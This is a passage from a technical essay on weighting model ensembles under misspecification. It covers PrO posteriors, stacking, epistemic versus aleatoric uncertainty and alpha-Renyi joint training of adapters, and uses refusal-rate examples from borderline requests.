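where P_Q is the prediction of the whole mixture. Each example contributes the ratio between a candidate's probability and the mixture's. At the coin's solution, model A has a ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 on heads and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 on tails, which averages to exactly 1. Model B's ratios, 1/3 and 2, also average to 1, so neither model gains on the other. If A's weight rose, the mixture would predict tails badly, B's ratio on tails would go up, and B would regain weight. An ordinary posterior has no such feedback, because a candidate's likelihood doesn't depend on what the other candidates already predict well.

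McLatchie and colleagues interpret the weight of a parameter value as the share of the data that it describes best. This is a fair approximation. For example, model A describes 60% of the tosses better than model B does, and it gets 57% of the weight.

Several earlier methods had moved towards the same criterion. Masegosa (2019), in *Learning under Model Misspecification*, showed that minimising the average of the losses gives the best prediction only if no mixture beats the best single model. For other cases Masegosa derived a tighter bound:

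loss of the average ≤ average of the losses − V

V = E[ Var_Q(p(y | x, θ)) / (2 max_θ p(y | x, θ)²) ]

The variance across models measures how much they disagree about the outcome that occurred. Subtracting V lowers the bound more when the models disagree more. The bound can be loose. With the ideal weights for the coin, V is 0.08 nats, but averaging reduces the loss by 0.34 nats. Even so, minimising the bound puts a weight of 0.61 on model A and gives a prediction of 0.62, which is nearly right.

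*PACᵐ-Bayes* (2020), by Morningstar, Alemi and Dillon, draws m models at a time from Q and scores the average of their predictions:

minimise −(1/n) Σᵢ E[ log (1/m) Σⱼ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θⱼ) ] + KL(Q ‖ π₀)/(βn)

With m = 1 and β = 1, the solution is the ordinary posterior. If we ignore the penalty, scoring two models together lowers the best weight on model A from 1 to 0.55.

In *Predictive variational inference*, Lai, Linero and Yao (2024) choose a distribution Q over the parameters from a convenient family to optimise the score of the averaged prediction. In one example, they fit a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 1 to data whose variance is 4. As data accumulate, the ordinary posterior for the mean shrinks to a point, but theirs settles at a variance of 3, which added to the model's variance of 1 matches the variance of the data. They interpret the result as an implicit hierarchical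 model, in which each observation has its own mean and Q describes how the means vary across the population. On electron-microscope images of a molecule whose bond angle varies, their method recovered the distribution of angles, while the ordinary posterior collapsed to a single angle.

But the spread in Q need not be unique. Lai and colleagues note that if the variance of the normal model is also free, either variation in the mean or a larger variance can explain the width of the data. Both give the same predictions, so the choice between them depends on the penalty. The spread across parameters can therefore depend on the prior as well as on the data.

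### What the theorems guarantee

McLatchie and colleagues allow Q to be any distribution, which removes the error that comes from restricting Q to a convenient family. Their main theorem compares the predictive error of the PrO posterior with that of a Gibbs posterior that uses the same score, where predictive error is the expected divergence of the prediction from the truth.

- If the model class contains the truth, the PrO posterior's error exceeds the Gibbs posterior's by at most a multiple of log(n)/√n.
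- Under non-trivial misspecification, the PrO posterior has a strictly smaller error once n is large enough, and its error is within a multiple of log(n)/√n of the best mixture's.
- Under convex recovery, the error itself shrinks to zero at this rate, while the Gibbs posterior's error does not.

A separate theorem covers trivial misspecification, where both posteriors approach the best single model and the PrO posterior has no advantage. The results assume independent examples and a prior that puts enough mass near the right answer. Log loss is harder to handle than bounded scores because it has no upper limit, and without additional conditions its rate may be slower than the one stated.

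log(n)/√n falls slowly, from 0.22 at a thousand examples to 0.014 at a million. The proof of strict superiority requires the error terms to be less than a quarter of the gap between the best mixture and the best single model. If the unstated constant were 1, a gap of 0.01 nats would require at least 50 million examples. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in the coin example, large gains can appear within a hundred observations. For small gains, though, the theorem guarantees little at realistic sample sizes.

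Because of the slow rate, a visible spread in a finite sample does not prove misspecification. When the model class contains the truth, the PrO posterior does concentrate, but in regular parametric models its theoretical width is proportional to n^(−1/4) rather than the usual n^(−1/2). A hundred times as much data therefore makes it about three times narrower instead of ten. McLatchie and colleagues attribute the slow rate to setting λₙ in proportion to √n, which keeps the prior influential for longer. They call the spread that remains in the limit irreducible uncertainty, and whether it should count as epistemic is disputed.

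The same paper proves that PrO predictions are calibrated under convex recovery. With log loss, a set of outcomes that the PrO prediction gives a 90% probability contains the actual outcome about 90% of the time in large samples. Bayesian averaging is not calibrated in the coin example, where it gives heads a probability of 0.9 but heads come up 60% of the time. Without convex recovery, some error remains however much data there is, and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also applies only to the mixture, so each member can be badly calibrated, as both coin models are.

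### Regressions, putts and galaxies

McLatchie and colleagues simulated 500 observations of an outcome that depended on two inputs. The coefficient of one input was either 2 or −2, with equal chance for each observation. The best single linear regression sets this coefficient near zero, which ignores an input that affects every outcome. The Gibbs posterior also set it near zero. The PrO posterior represented both values and predicted new data better on log loss and two other scores.

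They also tried heavy-tailed noise with a fixed coefficient, which they class as trivial misspecification, though under log loss it would not be trivial by their definition. Varying the coefficients widens the predictive distribution, so a mixture gives more probability to outliers that a single regression treats as almost impossible. Spread in a PrO posterior can therefore make up for a poor noise model even when the data contain no distinct groups.

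A classification task is closer to the case of conflicting labels. McLatchie and colleagues drew 1,000 points from a square and divided it into quadrants. Points at the top left always had label 0, those at the bottom right always had label 1, and those in the other two quadrants had either label with equal probability. Two steep logistic regressions can together reproduce this pattern almost exactly, one separating left from right and the other top from bottom. They agree in the two quadrants with fixed labels and contradict each other in the two with random labels, where their average prediction is one half.

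The ordinary posterior concentrated on a single boundary and gave overconfident predictions in the random quadrants. The PrO posterior kept several distinct boundaries, and its KL divergence from the truth was close to zero. In this task the members disagree where the labels conflict, as one would want from an ensemble of adapters.

The golf data, which record the distance and outcome of 5,988 putts by professional golfers, are harder to interpret. In a logistic regression of putting success on distance, the ordinary posterior concentrated on one curve, but the PrO posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks. McLatchie and colleagues suggest there may be two groups of golfers.

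The data can't establish this. Each putt is recorded as a success or failure, with no record of who took it, so the data show only the success rate at each distance. Two groups with different logistic curves would produce the same data as one group whose curve is the average of the two. The second peak could just mean that a logistic curve has the wrong shape. The same ambiguity arises when many people each label a borderline request once. A 50% refusal rate could mean that the labellers form two camps or that they are all undecided.

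Their analysis of house prices in 506 Boston districts shows how a group can be misleading. The PrO posterior again had two peaks, which they trace to a cluster of districts with median prices around $50,000. The cluster exists because the data set recorded all higher values as $50,000, but including it still improved the mixture's predictions.

The largest test used data on about 78,000 galaxies and quasars. A regression with 21 parameters predicted each object's redshift, the stretching of its light as the universe expands, from its brightness in several colour bands. The regression could not match the long upper tail of the redshifts. Intervals from the ordinary posterior were systematically overconfident at nominal levels above 90%. The PrO posterior had much better coverage, and much better log loss in tenfold cross-validation. Convex recovery is unlikely to hold exactly here, so these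 results are some evidence that calibration can be approximately right without it.

McLatchie and colleagues used small groups of interacting parameter values for these computations, with 16 to 64 values in the simulated tasks. They say naive versions are infeasible in high dimensions and need careful tuning. Adapters would therefore need a different training method.

### Two objections

The PrO posterior is closely related to mixture modelling. Statisticians have long fitted models of the form Σₘ ωₘ p(y | x, θₘ), and the PrO criterion without its prior penalty is nonparametric maximum likelihood, an established way of estimating a mixing distribution. But McLatchie and colleagues argue that a Bayesian mixture model needs priors on the number of components and on their weights, whereas the PrO posterior needs a prior only on the parameters of the original model. Those parameters also keep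 their meaning, so in the golf example every value in the PrO posterior is still an effect of distance on the odds of success.

The reply shows a difference in how one specifies and interprets the model, but not in the predictions it aims for. With enough data, a sufficiently flexible mixture model would approach the same best mixture as Minka's posterior over combinations. The practical differences appear in small samples. When Yao and colleagues compared stacking with a Bayesian mixture of three regressions on 4 to 50 observations, the mixture model predicted worse and took about 30 times as long to run. The objection is therefore largely right about what the PrO posterior estimates, but this is little reason to avoid using it.

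The complaint that the update is not coherent is harder to dismiss. McLatchie and colleagues acknowledge that the PrO posterior can't be updated batch by batch, as an ordinary posterior can. The ratios in its formula depend on the whole mixture, so when new data change the mixture, they also change the ratios for the old examples.

In the coin example, the prediction can depend heavily on how the tosses are grouped and ordered. Suppose an analyst starts with equal weights and applies the PrO criterion to 60 heads and 40 tails, with λₙ = n. Processing all 100 tosses together gives a prediction of 0.60. If the analyst processes the heads first and then uses the result as the prior for the tails, the prediction is 0.41. In the opposite order it is 0.90. Bayes' rule gives the same prediction in all three cases.

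Sorted batches are an extreme case, and batches that each resemble the whole data set would do far less damage. But anyone who uses the method has to either keep the old data and refit, or accept that the order of training affects the weights. That dependence may be acceptable for prediction, since the coherent answer in the coin example is also the one that predicts 0.90.

### Weighting programs written by a language model

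Stacking has recently been applied to models that no person wrote. In a method called Large Language Bayes, a language model turns a written description of a problem into many small statistical programs, and BMA weights them after each has been fitted to the data. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, replaced the BMA weights with stacked ones, using an approximate leave-one-out score and a penalty that keeps the weights near those of BMA. They generated 250 programs for each of three tasks, which were to predict the annual losses of US counties from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. Each task had 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing. A higher test score is better:

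| Task | Largest BMA weight | Stacked weights | BMA test score | Stacking test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238, 0.003 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

BMA put nearly all the weight on one program after only 20 observations. Stacking spread the weight but did not predict noticeably better, and the small differences are weak evidence with ten test counties per task. Bhide and colleagues consider the spread a better representation of model uncertainty, but they say their experiments do not show that the weights recover the true epistemic uncertainty.

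On the flood task, stacking moved 41% of the weight to a second program, but the test score stayed the same to three decimal places, probably because the two programs make almost identical predictions. Bhide and colleagues removed programs with duplicate code, but differently written programs can still express the same model. The weights can therefore be spread across programs that hardly disagree.

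## Is spread that survives unlimited data still epistemic uncertainty?

The usual way to put a number on an ensemble's spread starts from entropy, the log loss that a forecaster expects if the forecast probabilities are correct:

H(p) = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x), summed over all outcomes y

If an ensemble has weights wₖ and a pooled prediction p̄, the entropy of the pooled prediction divides exactly into two parts:

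H(p̄) = Σₖ wₖ H(pₖ) + Σₖ wₖ KL(pₖ ‖ p̄)

The first part is the members' average entropy, and the second is their average KL divergence from the pool. The second part equals the mutual information between the outcome and the member's identity, which is how much a forecaster would expect to learn about the outcome from finding out which member is right. Researchers commonly report the first part as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic uncertainty. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) traces the practice to Yarin Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis.

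With the stacked weights from the coin example, the pooled prediction of heads is 0.6 and its entropy is 0.673 nats. Model A has an entropy of 0.325 and model B 0.500, for a weighted average of 0.400. The remaining 0.273 nats, about 41% of the total, would count as epistemic uncertainty, even though the pooled prediction already equals the true probability and more tosses would not improve it.

A single model that gives heads a probability of 0.6 makes the same prediction but has a mutual information of zero. Mutual information is zero for any single probabilistic model, as *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes, because the calculation treats the model's probabilities as precisely known. At the other extreme, a mixture could give a weight of 0.6 to a model that always predicts heads and 0.4 to one that always predicts tails. It would also give heads a probability of 0.6,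 but all 0.673 nats would count as epistemic. The tosses therefore don't limit how the total divides between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

| Prediction | Heads | Total entropy | Members' average entropy | Mutual information | KL divergence from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, equal weights | 0.55 | 0.688 | 0.413 | 0.275 | 0.005 |
| A and B, stacked weights | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.400 | 0.273 | 0 |
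| BMA after many tosses | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.311 |
| One model at 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0 | 0 |

The mutual information is nearly the same under the equal weights, which use no data, and the stacked weights, which are ideal. It is zero for both the worst prediction in the table and one of the two perfect ones. For the ten adapters split between refusal probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the mutual information is 0.495 nats out of 0.693.

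### Conflict or ignorance

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information doesn't behave like a measure of ignorance. Complete ignorance about a coin is usually represented by treating every heads probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Epistemic uncertainty should then be at its maximum, but the mutual information is only 0.193 nats. It reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats for someone who thinks the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, even though that person knows a great deal and needs only one toss to learn the rest. The stacked coins, at 0.273 nats, also score higher than complete ignorance.

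Mutual information also depends on where a person's beliefs are centered. It is 0.027 nats for beliefs spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 and 0.030 nats for beliefs spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85, although the second range is no wider and the person knows no less about the coin.

Wimmer and colleagues doubt that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to the total. Before any data arrive, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If both use the same scale, this leaves nothing for aleatoric uncertainty, even when the outcome is noisy. They trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of two standard data sets, expecting the aleatoric estimate to rise towards its true value as the data increased. In three of four cases it started high and fell, so the estimate of irreducible uncertainty had included some that more data could remove.

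One reply is that "epistemic" can legitimately mean either ignorance or conflict. Kirchhof and colleagues, in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (2025), consider it equally well grounded to count the models that remain plausible and to measure how much those models disagree. Alamri and colleagues go further and reject judging such measures by axioms. They hold that a measure follows from the choice of loss function, so different measures are answers to different problems.

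With squared error, for example, the disagreement term becomes the variance of the members' probabilities, a measure that Sale and colleagues proposed in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024). For the stacked coins, the variance is 0.12 out of a total uncertainty of 0.24, so half of the uncertainty counts as epistemic instead of 41%. Variance doesn't depend on where beliefs lie, which answers one of the objections. But complete ignorance has a variance of only 0.083, less than that of the coins, so the main objection still applies.

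That objection is to calling the conflict between models A and B a lack of knowledge. Nobody disputes that 0.273 nats correctly measures how large the conflict is.

### Reducible by more data

Many researchers would say that spread that survives unlimited data isn't epistemic, because they define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) quotes what it calls the field's most-cited definition, "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data", from a 2017 paper by Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal. The coins' spread would survive any number of tosses, so by this definition it isn't epistemic.

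Bickford Smith and colleagues make the definition precise in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. With log loss, reducible uncertainty is the entropy of the current prediction minus the expected entropy of the prediction after unlimited new data. Its value depends on the loss, the learning method, and how the new data are gathered.

Mutual information is only an estimate of how much predictive entropy will fall with more data. Suppose a Bayesian takes the weights 4/7 and 3/7 as the probabilities that A or B is the true coin. They expect further tosses to reveal which it is, leaving an entropy of 0.325 nats with probability 4/7 or 0.500 nats with probability 3/7. The expected fall is 0.273 nats, which is exactly the mutual information. Mutual information is therefore the right forecast in the M-closed setting, where one of the candidates is true.

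The real coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the forecast fails. BMA settles on model A, so the entropy of its prediction falls by 0.348 nats, more than the Bayesian expected, but its log loss rises from 0.673 to 0.984. Under stacking, the prediction stays at 0.6 and the reducible uncertainty is zero. When the models are wrong, a learning method can therefore make its predictions worse by reducing its uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues accordingly warn against using a model's uncertainty alone to decide whether to trust it.

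They also found that mutual information can be a poor forecast when the model class is correct but the data are few. In their simulations, it tracked how much could be learned about the parameters from the next observation more closely than it tracked the long-run fall in entropy. This may explain why it works well for choosing which examples to label next, where only the short run matters.

If uncertainty is either epistemic or aleatoric and the coins' spread isn't epistemic, it must be aleatoric. That is reasonable here, since the coin and the stacked prediction both have an entropy of 0.673 nats. But Kirchhof and colleagues find that researchers also disagree about what aleatoric uncertainty is. Some define it as the risk that the best model in the class would still have after unlimited data, while others count only the variation in the outcome given the input. For a forecaster who must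 use A or B alone, the first definition gives 0.984 nats and the second 0.673. The difference of 0.311 nats arises entirely because the class is so narrow.

Most practitioners leave this error out of epistemic uncertainty, either because they assume their model class is large enough or because they overlook the problem, according to *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022). A third convention includes the error, so under it epistemic uncertainty can survive unlimited data from the same source.

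### When the model class fails

McLatchie and colleagues argue that uncertainty ought to survive when the model class fails. They think that concentration on the best of several bad models is at odds with how scientists understand uncertainty, and give two examples from physics. The muon is a heavier relative of the electron, and by their account the Standard Model of particle physics mispredicts its magnetic moment. The standard model of cosmology predicts a rate of expansion for the universe that measurements contradict, a problem known as the Hubble tension. More data of the same kind would not reassure a physicist in either case, because no setting of the theory's parameters fits. (Newer calculations have largely closed the muon gap, but the argument doesn't depend on it.)

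The analogy with an ensemble is imperfect. *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that physicists usually use "the model" to mean a theory of the underlying process, while machine-learning researchers usually mean a trained function or class of functions. Physicists troubled by the Hubble tension doubt their theory, or perhaps the measurements, but they don't think the universe expands at one rate four sevenths of the time and at another rate the rest of the time.

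A PrO posterior fitted to both kinds of evidence about the expansion rate would divide its weight between two rates, roughly in proportion to the data behind each. Doubling the number of measurements of one kind would shift weight towards the rate they favour without giving anyone a better reason to believe in it, so the weights would not be degrees of belief. The two peaks would still be a useful warning that something is wrong.

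The amount of spread also does not show how badly the model class fails. When the coin lands heads 95% of the time, only model A keeps any weight, so the spread is zero, but the prediction is still 0.017 nats from the truth. At 60% heads, the spread is 0.273 nats, yet the mixture predicts perfectly, so there is good reason to doubt both models but not their mixture.

The irreducible uncertainty that McLatchie and colleagues describe doesn't fit well as either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty, because more data can't remove it, but it comes from the models rather than the coin. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) puts doubt about whether the model class is adequate in a third category, ontological uncertainty. A separate name seems sensible because Bayesian updating within a class can't resolve doubt about the class itself.

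*Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) counts the failure of a model class as epistemic. It defines epistemic uncertainty by how far a prediction is likely to be from the truth, including errors that all members of an ensemble share. Spread can't reveal a shared error. In one of their simulations, an ensemble of neural networks missed a rapidly varying curve in a region with almost no noise. Its members agreed, so the epistemic estimate stayed low, and the calculation attributed the error to noise in the data. *DEUP* (2021) makes the same point about measures of dispersion in general.

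By that definition, the last column of the coin table gives the epistemic uncertainty, which is 0.311 nats for BMA and zero for the stacked mixture. Mutual information is instead zero for BMA and 0.273 nats for the mixture.

### Data of a different kind

Young keeps mutual information as the definition of epistemic uncertainty but drops the idea that more data must reduce it. The argument rests on a small example, adapted here to borderline requests. Suppose every training label is for a request from the general public, and the labels split evenly between refusing and complying. A locksmiths' association has its own rule for requests from its members, which is either always to refuse or always to comply. The two rules are equally likely beforehand, and the training labels carry no information about which one the association uses.

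When a member of the association sends a request, the probability of a refusal is one half, so the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats. Someone who knew the rule would have no uncertainty, so all 0.693 nats are mutual information and none are aleatoric. Even a million more labels from the public would not change this uncertainty, but one label from the association would remove it.

In general, Young lets J stand for the hidden fact (here the rule), D for the data and Y for the outcome in question, and defines epistemic uncertainty as

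I(J; Y | D) = H(Y | D) − H(Y | J, D)

This is the average amount by which knowing J would reduce the uncertainty about Y. In the construction, all of the uncertainty is epistemic by the standard measure, and none is aleatoric. Under the standard definition, it isn't epistemic, because more training data wouldn't remove it, so it must be aleatoric if those are the only two categories. The measure and the definition are therefore inconsistent.

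The way out is to ask which data someone could collect. Young calls a set of possible ways of collecting data an acquisition class, and divides uncertainty into three parts:

- Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if J were known.
- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty would disappear with more data from the same source.
- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty would disappear only with data from a different source.

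Labels from one source can be much more useful than labels from another. If the association followed its rule only 90% of the time, the epistemic part would be 0.368 nats. Labels from the public would still never reduce it, but ten labels from the association would bring it below 0.007 nats. If one training label in a thousand came from the association, this uncertainty would eventually vanish, but at least a quarter of it would remain after 780 labels.

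New data can even increase epistemic uncertainty in this sense. If two fair coins are tossed out of sight, knowing how the first landed doesn't help predict the second, so their mutual information is zero. Suppose someone then reports only that the two match. Anyone who learned how the first landed would now also know the second, so the mutual information rises to 0.693 nats, although the second coin is just as hard to predict as before without seeing the first.

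One could object that the reducibility definition isn't meant so literally, and that "reducible" only means reducible in principle by some data. Young replies that this concedes the point, because reducibility then depends on which data one has in mind. People also rely on the literal reading in practice. Some systems collect more examples from the usual source when epistemic uncertainty is high, and some researchers validate a measure by checking that it shrinks as the data set grows. The reply seems right, though one could still keep the old definition and give up the measure instead.

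The construction doesn't settle the case of the coins, because it needs a hidden fact and there may not be one. If someone picks coin A or coin B before every toss, with probabilities 4/7 and 3/7, seeing which coin it was would cut the average entropy from 0.673 to 0.400 nats. The difference of 0.273 nats would then be real epistemic uncertainty, because looking at the coin would remove it, though more tosses would not. If there is instead a single bent coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the 0.273 nats don't correspond to anything that anyone could find out. The record of tosses would look the same in both cases.

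*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the example of a die, whose roll is random only for a model that ignores the microscopic details. Such details would also help predict a bent coin's tosses, but they need not divide the tosses into an A kind and a B kind. Mutual information between the outcome and an ensemble's members is therefore epistemic in Young's sense only if the members correspond to something real. Young also proves that the spread of trained ensembles can fail to track the true quantity even when a hidden fact exists.

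### One member or the whole ensemble

Alamri and colleagues make the label depend on what the operator means to deploy. They start from what they call subjective risk. Ordinary log loss draws outcomes from the truth p* and scores the model's probabilities. Subjective risk draws outcomes from the model q and scores the true probabilities:

R = −Σ q(y | x) log p*(y | x)

It is high when a model gives substantial probability to outcomes that hardly ever happen, which they liken to hallucination.

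To turn the stacked coins into an ensemble with equal weights, take four copies of model A and three of model B. An operator who plans to deploy one of the seven, but hasn't decided which, faces the average subjective risk of the members:

average R = KL(p̄ ‖ p*) + mutual information + members' average entropy

For the coins this is 0 + 0.273 + 0.400 = 0.673 nats. Disagreement appears as a separate term, and it is epistemic because the operator doesn't know which model will be used. An operator who deploys all seven as one pooled predictor has

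R = KL(p̄ ‖ p*) + H(p̄)

which is 0 + 0.673. The total is the same, but there is no longer a choice of model to be uncertain about. The 0.273 nats have become part of the pooled prediction's entropy, which most people would call aleatoric.

The same term can also count as a benefit, because when Alamri and colleagues break the pooled predictor's risk down by member, they subtract disagreement as diversity. In the coin example, the members' average error, KL(pₖ ‖ p*), is 0.273 nats, and their disagreement cancels it exactly. Alamri and colleagues conclude that no quantity is epistemic because of its formula alone.

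Although the two risks are equal, the operator's choice of system makes a large difference under ordinary log loss, which is 1.015 nats per toss for a random member and 0.673 for the pool. An operator who must choose a single member therefore has a practical reason to care about the spread, and pooling removes that reason.

This proposal is the most useful one for deciding what to call the 0.273 nats, but it offers little help in finding what would reduce them. If the operator pools the ten adapters, all 0.693 nats of their uncertainty about a refusal become aleatoric, even if one question to the user would remove most of it. That label could discourage the operator from asking.

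Kirchhof and colleagues discuss this difficulty for chatbots. The conversation so far may leave the right answer uncertain, however much the model is trained. This uncertainty looks aleatoric, but a follow-up question may remove it. They cite the engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen, who concluded that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" mainly indicate which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. An operator learns more from the cause of the spread and what would shrink it than from either label.

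### Three sources of spread

Leaving aside differences that the training procedure itself introduces, an ensemble's members can disagree for three reasons.

Adapters may disagree because there is too little data. Several fit the few available labels about equally well but differ on a new request. More examples shrink this spread if they come from a source relevant to the request, as the association's labels did and the public's didn't. Of the three, only this kind of spread fits Kendall and Gal's definition of epistemic uncertainty.

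The model class may be too narrow. Models A and B disagree because neither can predict 0.6, and a richer class that includes a model at 0.6 can make that prediction without their disagreement. The spread may still remain, since the mixture and the new model predict equally well and the prior may decide between them. The richer class also doesn't make the coin more predictable, because the total entropy stays at 0.673 nats even if the mutual information falls from 0.273 nats to zero. If no mixture of the old models had matched the truth, the richer class could also have improved the prediction.

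Finally, the people or contexts behind the data may differ. Suppose that half of the labellers refuse the borderline request 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, and that the ten adapters have learned these two policies. More anonymous labels would confirm the split. A more flexible adapter could predict 0.5 by itself, which would remove the spread but leave the entropy at 0.693 nats. Knowing which group's policy applies would reduce the entropy to 0.199 nats. The adapters lack an input, such as who is asking or in what setting. *JUCAL* gives the example of a model that predicts from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month. There is a good deal of apparent noise, but much of it disappears once the model also has the location.

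## How can adapters be trained to stay apart where the data conflict?

In an ordinary ensemble, each adapter trains on all of the data with a loss that doesn't depend on the other adapters' predictions. The PrO posterior of McLatchie and colleagues does make the models depend on each other's predictions, but their method of computing it is impractical for models with millions of parameters. In *Soft Specialists*, Cordero-Encinar and colleagues instead train a small set of adapters together, with a loss that has an adjustable setting α. Near α = 0, every adapter has to fit all of the data by itself, while at α = 1 only their averaged predictions have to fit it, which is the PrO criterion.

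### Between the average loss and the loss of the average

For a distribution Q over parameters, the α-Rényi loss on one training example is

ℓ_α(Q) = −(1/α) log ∫ p(y | x, θ)^α dQ(θ), with 0 < α ≤ 1

The full objective adds these losses over the data set, plus a penalty λ KL(Q ‖ π₀) for moving away from the prior.

At α = 1 the loss is the log loss of the pooled prediction. When α is close to 0, p^α is approximately 1 + α log p, so the integral is approximately 1 + α ∫ log p dQ. The loss then approaches −∫ log p dQ, the average of the models' separate losses. Adding the penalty gives variational Bayes, a standard way to approximate a posterior that is too hard to compute exactly.

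For a fixed Q, the loss falls as α rises, unless all the models give the outcome the same probability. A larger α gives more influence to the models that predicted the outcome well. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues compare this to risk-seeking in finance, where the best results count for more than the worst.

With the two coin models, a small α is enough to prevent BMA's all-or-nothing result. Moving a little weight from model A to model B lowers the expected loss if the expected value of (p_B / p_A)^α is above 1. For the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, this holds for every α above about 0.05.

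### How members share an example

Take M members with equal weights, and write pᵢ for the probability that member i gives to the training response. The loss is then

ℓ_α = −(1/α) log [ (1/M) Σⱼ pⱼ^α ]

If log pᵢ rises slightly, the loss falls at the rate

wᵢ = pᵢ^α / Σⱼ pⱼ^α

By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to member i's parameters is −wᵢ ∇ log pᵢ. This is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by wᵢ, the member's responsibility for the example. The responsibilities add up to one, so the members share a fixed amount of training signal from each example, and those that already assign the example higher probability get more.

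Suppose the training response is a refusal, and one adapter refuses with probability 0.95 while another refuses with probability 0.05. At α = 1, the first adapter has 19 times the responsibility of the second. The ratio falls to 10.5 at α = 0.8 and 4.4 at α = 0.5, and it approaches 1 as α goes to zero.

The same weights also solve a small optimisation problem for each example. Among all ways R of weighting the members, they minimise

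Σᵢ Rᵢ (−log pᵢ) + (1/α) KL(R ‖ equal weights)

Each example can favour the members that suit it, at a price for departing from equal weights, and a larger α makes this cheaper.

Mixture-of-experts language models also have specialised parts, but they include a trained network that routes each input to some of them. The α-Rényi ensemble has no router. Computing a responsibility requires the training response, so responsibilities can't be used to choose among the specialists for a new request, and the ensemble averages its members equally.

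### The training loop

For supervised fine-tuning, training proceeds as follows:

1. Freeze the base model and attach M adapters with different random starting values.
2. Draw a small batch of requests and responses.
3. For each member and each example, add up the log probabilities of the tokens in the response.
4. Combine the members' totals into the α-Rényi loss, average over the batch, and add a small penalty on large adapter parameters.
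5. Update all the adapters with AdamW, a standard gradient-based optimiser, and return to step 2.

The members affect one another only through the totals in step 3, so coordinating joint training adds little overhead. In *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures* (Lin, Frazier and colleagues, 2026), training eight adapters jointly with closely related losses took 0.84 to 1.14 times as long as training them independently.

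The DPO version makes the usual comparison with the frozen reference model separately for each member, where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one:

Δᵢ = log [pᵢ(y⁺ | x) / pᵢ(y⁻ | x)] − log [p_ref(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x)]

The Bradley–Terry model turns this margin into a probability that the labeller prefers y⁺:

rᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔᵢ))

The constant β sets how strongly the margin affects the probability. The loss and responsibilities are the same as before, with rᵢ in place of pᵢ, and the gradient for member i is −wᵢ β (1 − rᵢ) ∇Δᵢ. This gradient is small for a member that gets the pair badly wrong, because wᵢ is small, and for one that already gives the right order a probability close to 1, because 1 − rᵢ is small. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues used this version, with ten adapters, α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, to obtain the refusal rates given at the start.

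### A generalist and two specialists

A small example in *Soft Specialists* shows how α affects the kind of model that gains weight. Three candidates give these probabilities to the correct responses in two training examples:

| Candidate | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Specialist a | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Specialist b | 0.01 | 0.9 |

With equal prior weights, an ordinary posterior weights each adapter in proportion to the product of the probabilities in its row. This product is 0.09 for the generalist and 0.009 for each specialist, so the generalist gets ten times the posterior weight of either specialist. But an equal mixture of the two specialists gives each correct response a probability of 0.455, which is higher than the generalist's 0.3.

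The distribution Q that minimises the α-Rényi objective satisfies

Q(θ) ∝ π₀(θ) × exp[ (1/λα) Σᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)^α / Aᵢ ]

where Aᵢ is the average of p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)^α under Q itself. The two examples mirror each other, so A₁ and A₂ are equal, and a specialist outweighs the generalist exactly when

0.9^α + 0.01^α > 2 × 0.3^α

The two sides are equal at α ≈ 0.56. Below that value, a specialist loses more by failing on one example than it gains by succeeding on the other. At α = 1, with equal priors and λ = 1, each specialist gets about twice the weight of the generalist. With many examples of both kinds, the prior penalty would hardly matter, and almost all the weight would move from the generalist to the specialists as α rose past 0.56.

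### When one model could fit exactly

Add a third coin model, C, which gives heads a probability of 0.6 and so matches the real coin. With weights of 4/7 on A and 3/7 on B, the expected losses are:

| α | A and B mixed | C alone |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1.015 | 0.673 |
| 0.5 | 0.830 | 0.673 |
| 0.8 | 0.731 | 0.673 |
| 1 | 0.673 | 0.673 |

At α = 1 the mixture and the single coin, C, tie because they make the same pooled prediction, but any α below 1 favours C. Cordero-Encinar and colleagues prove more generally that if the model class contains the truth, then for α below 1 every minimiser of the expected loss puts all its weight on models that are exactly right, whereas at α = 1 only the pooled prediction has to be right.

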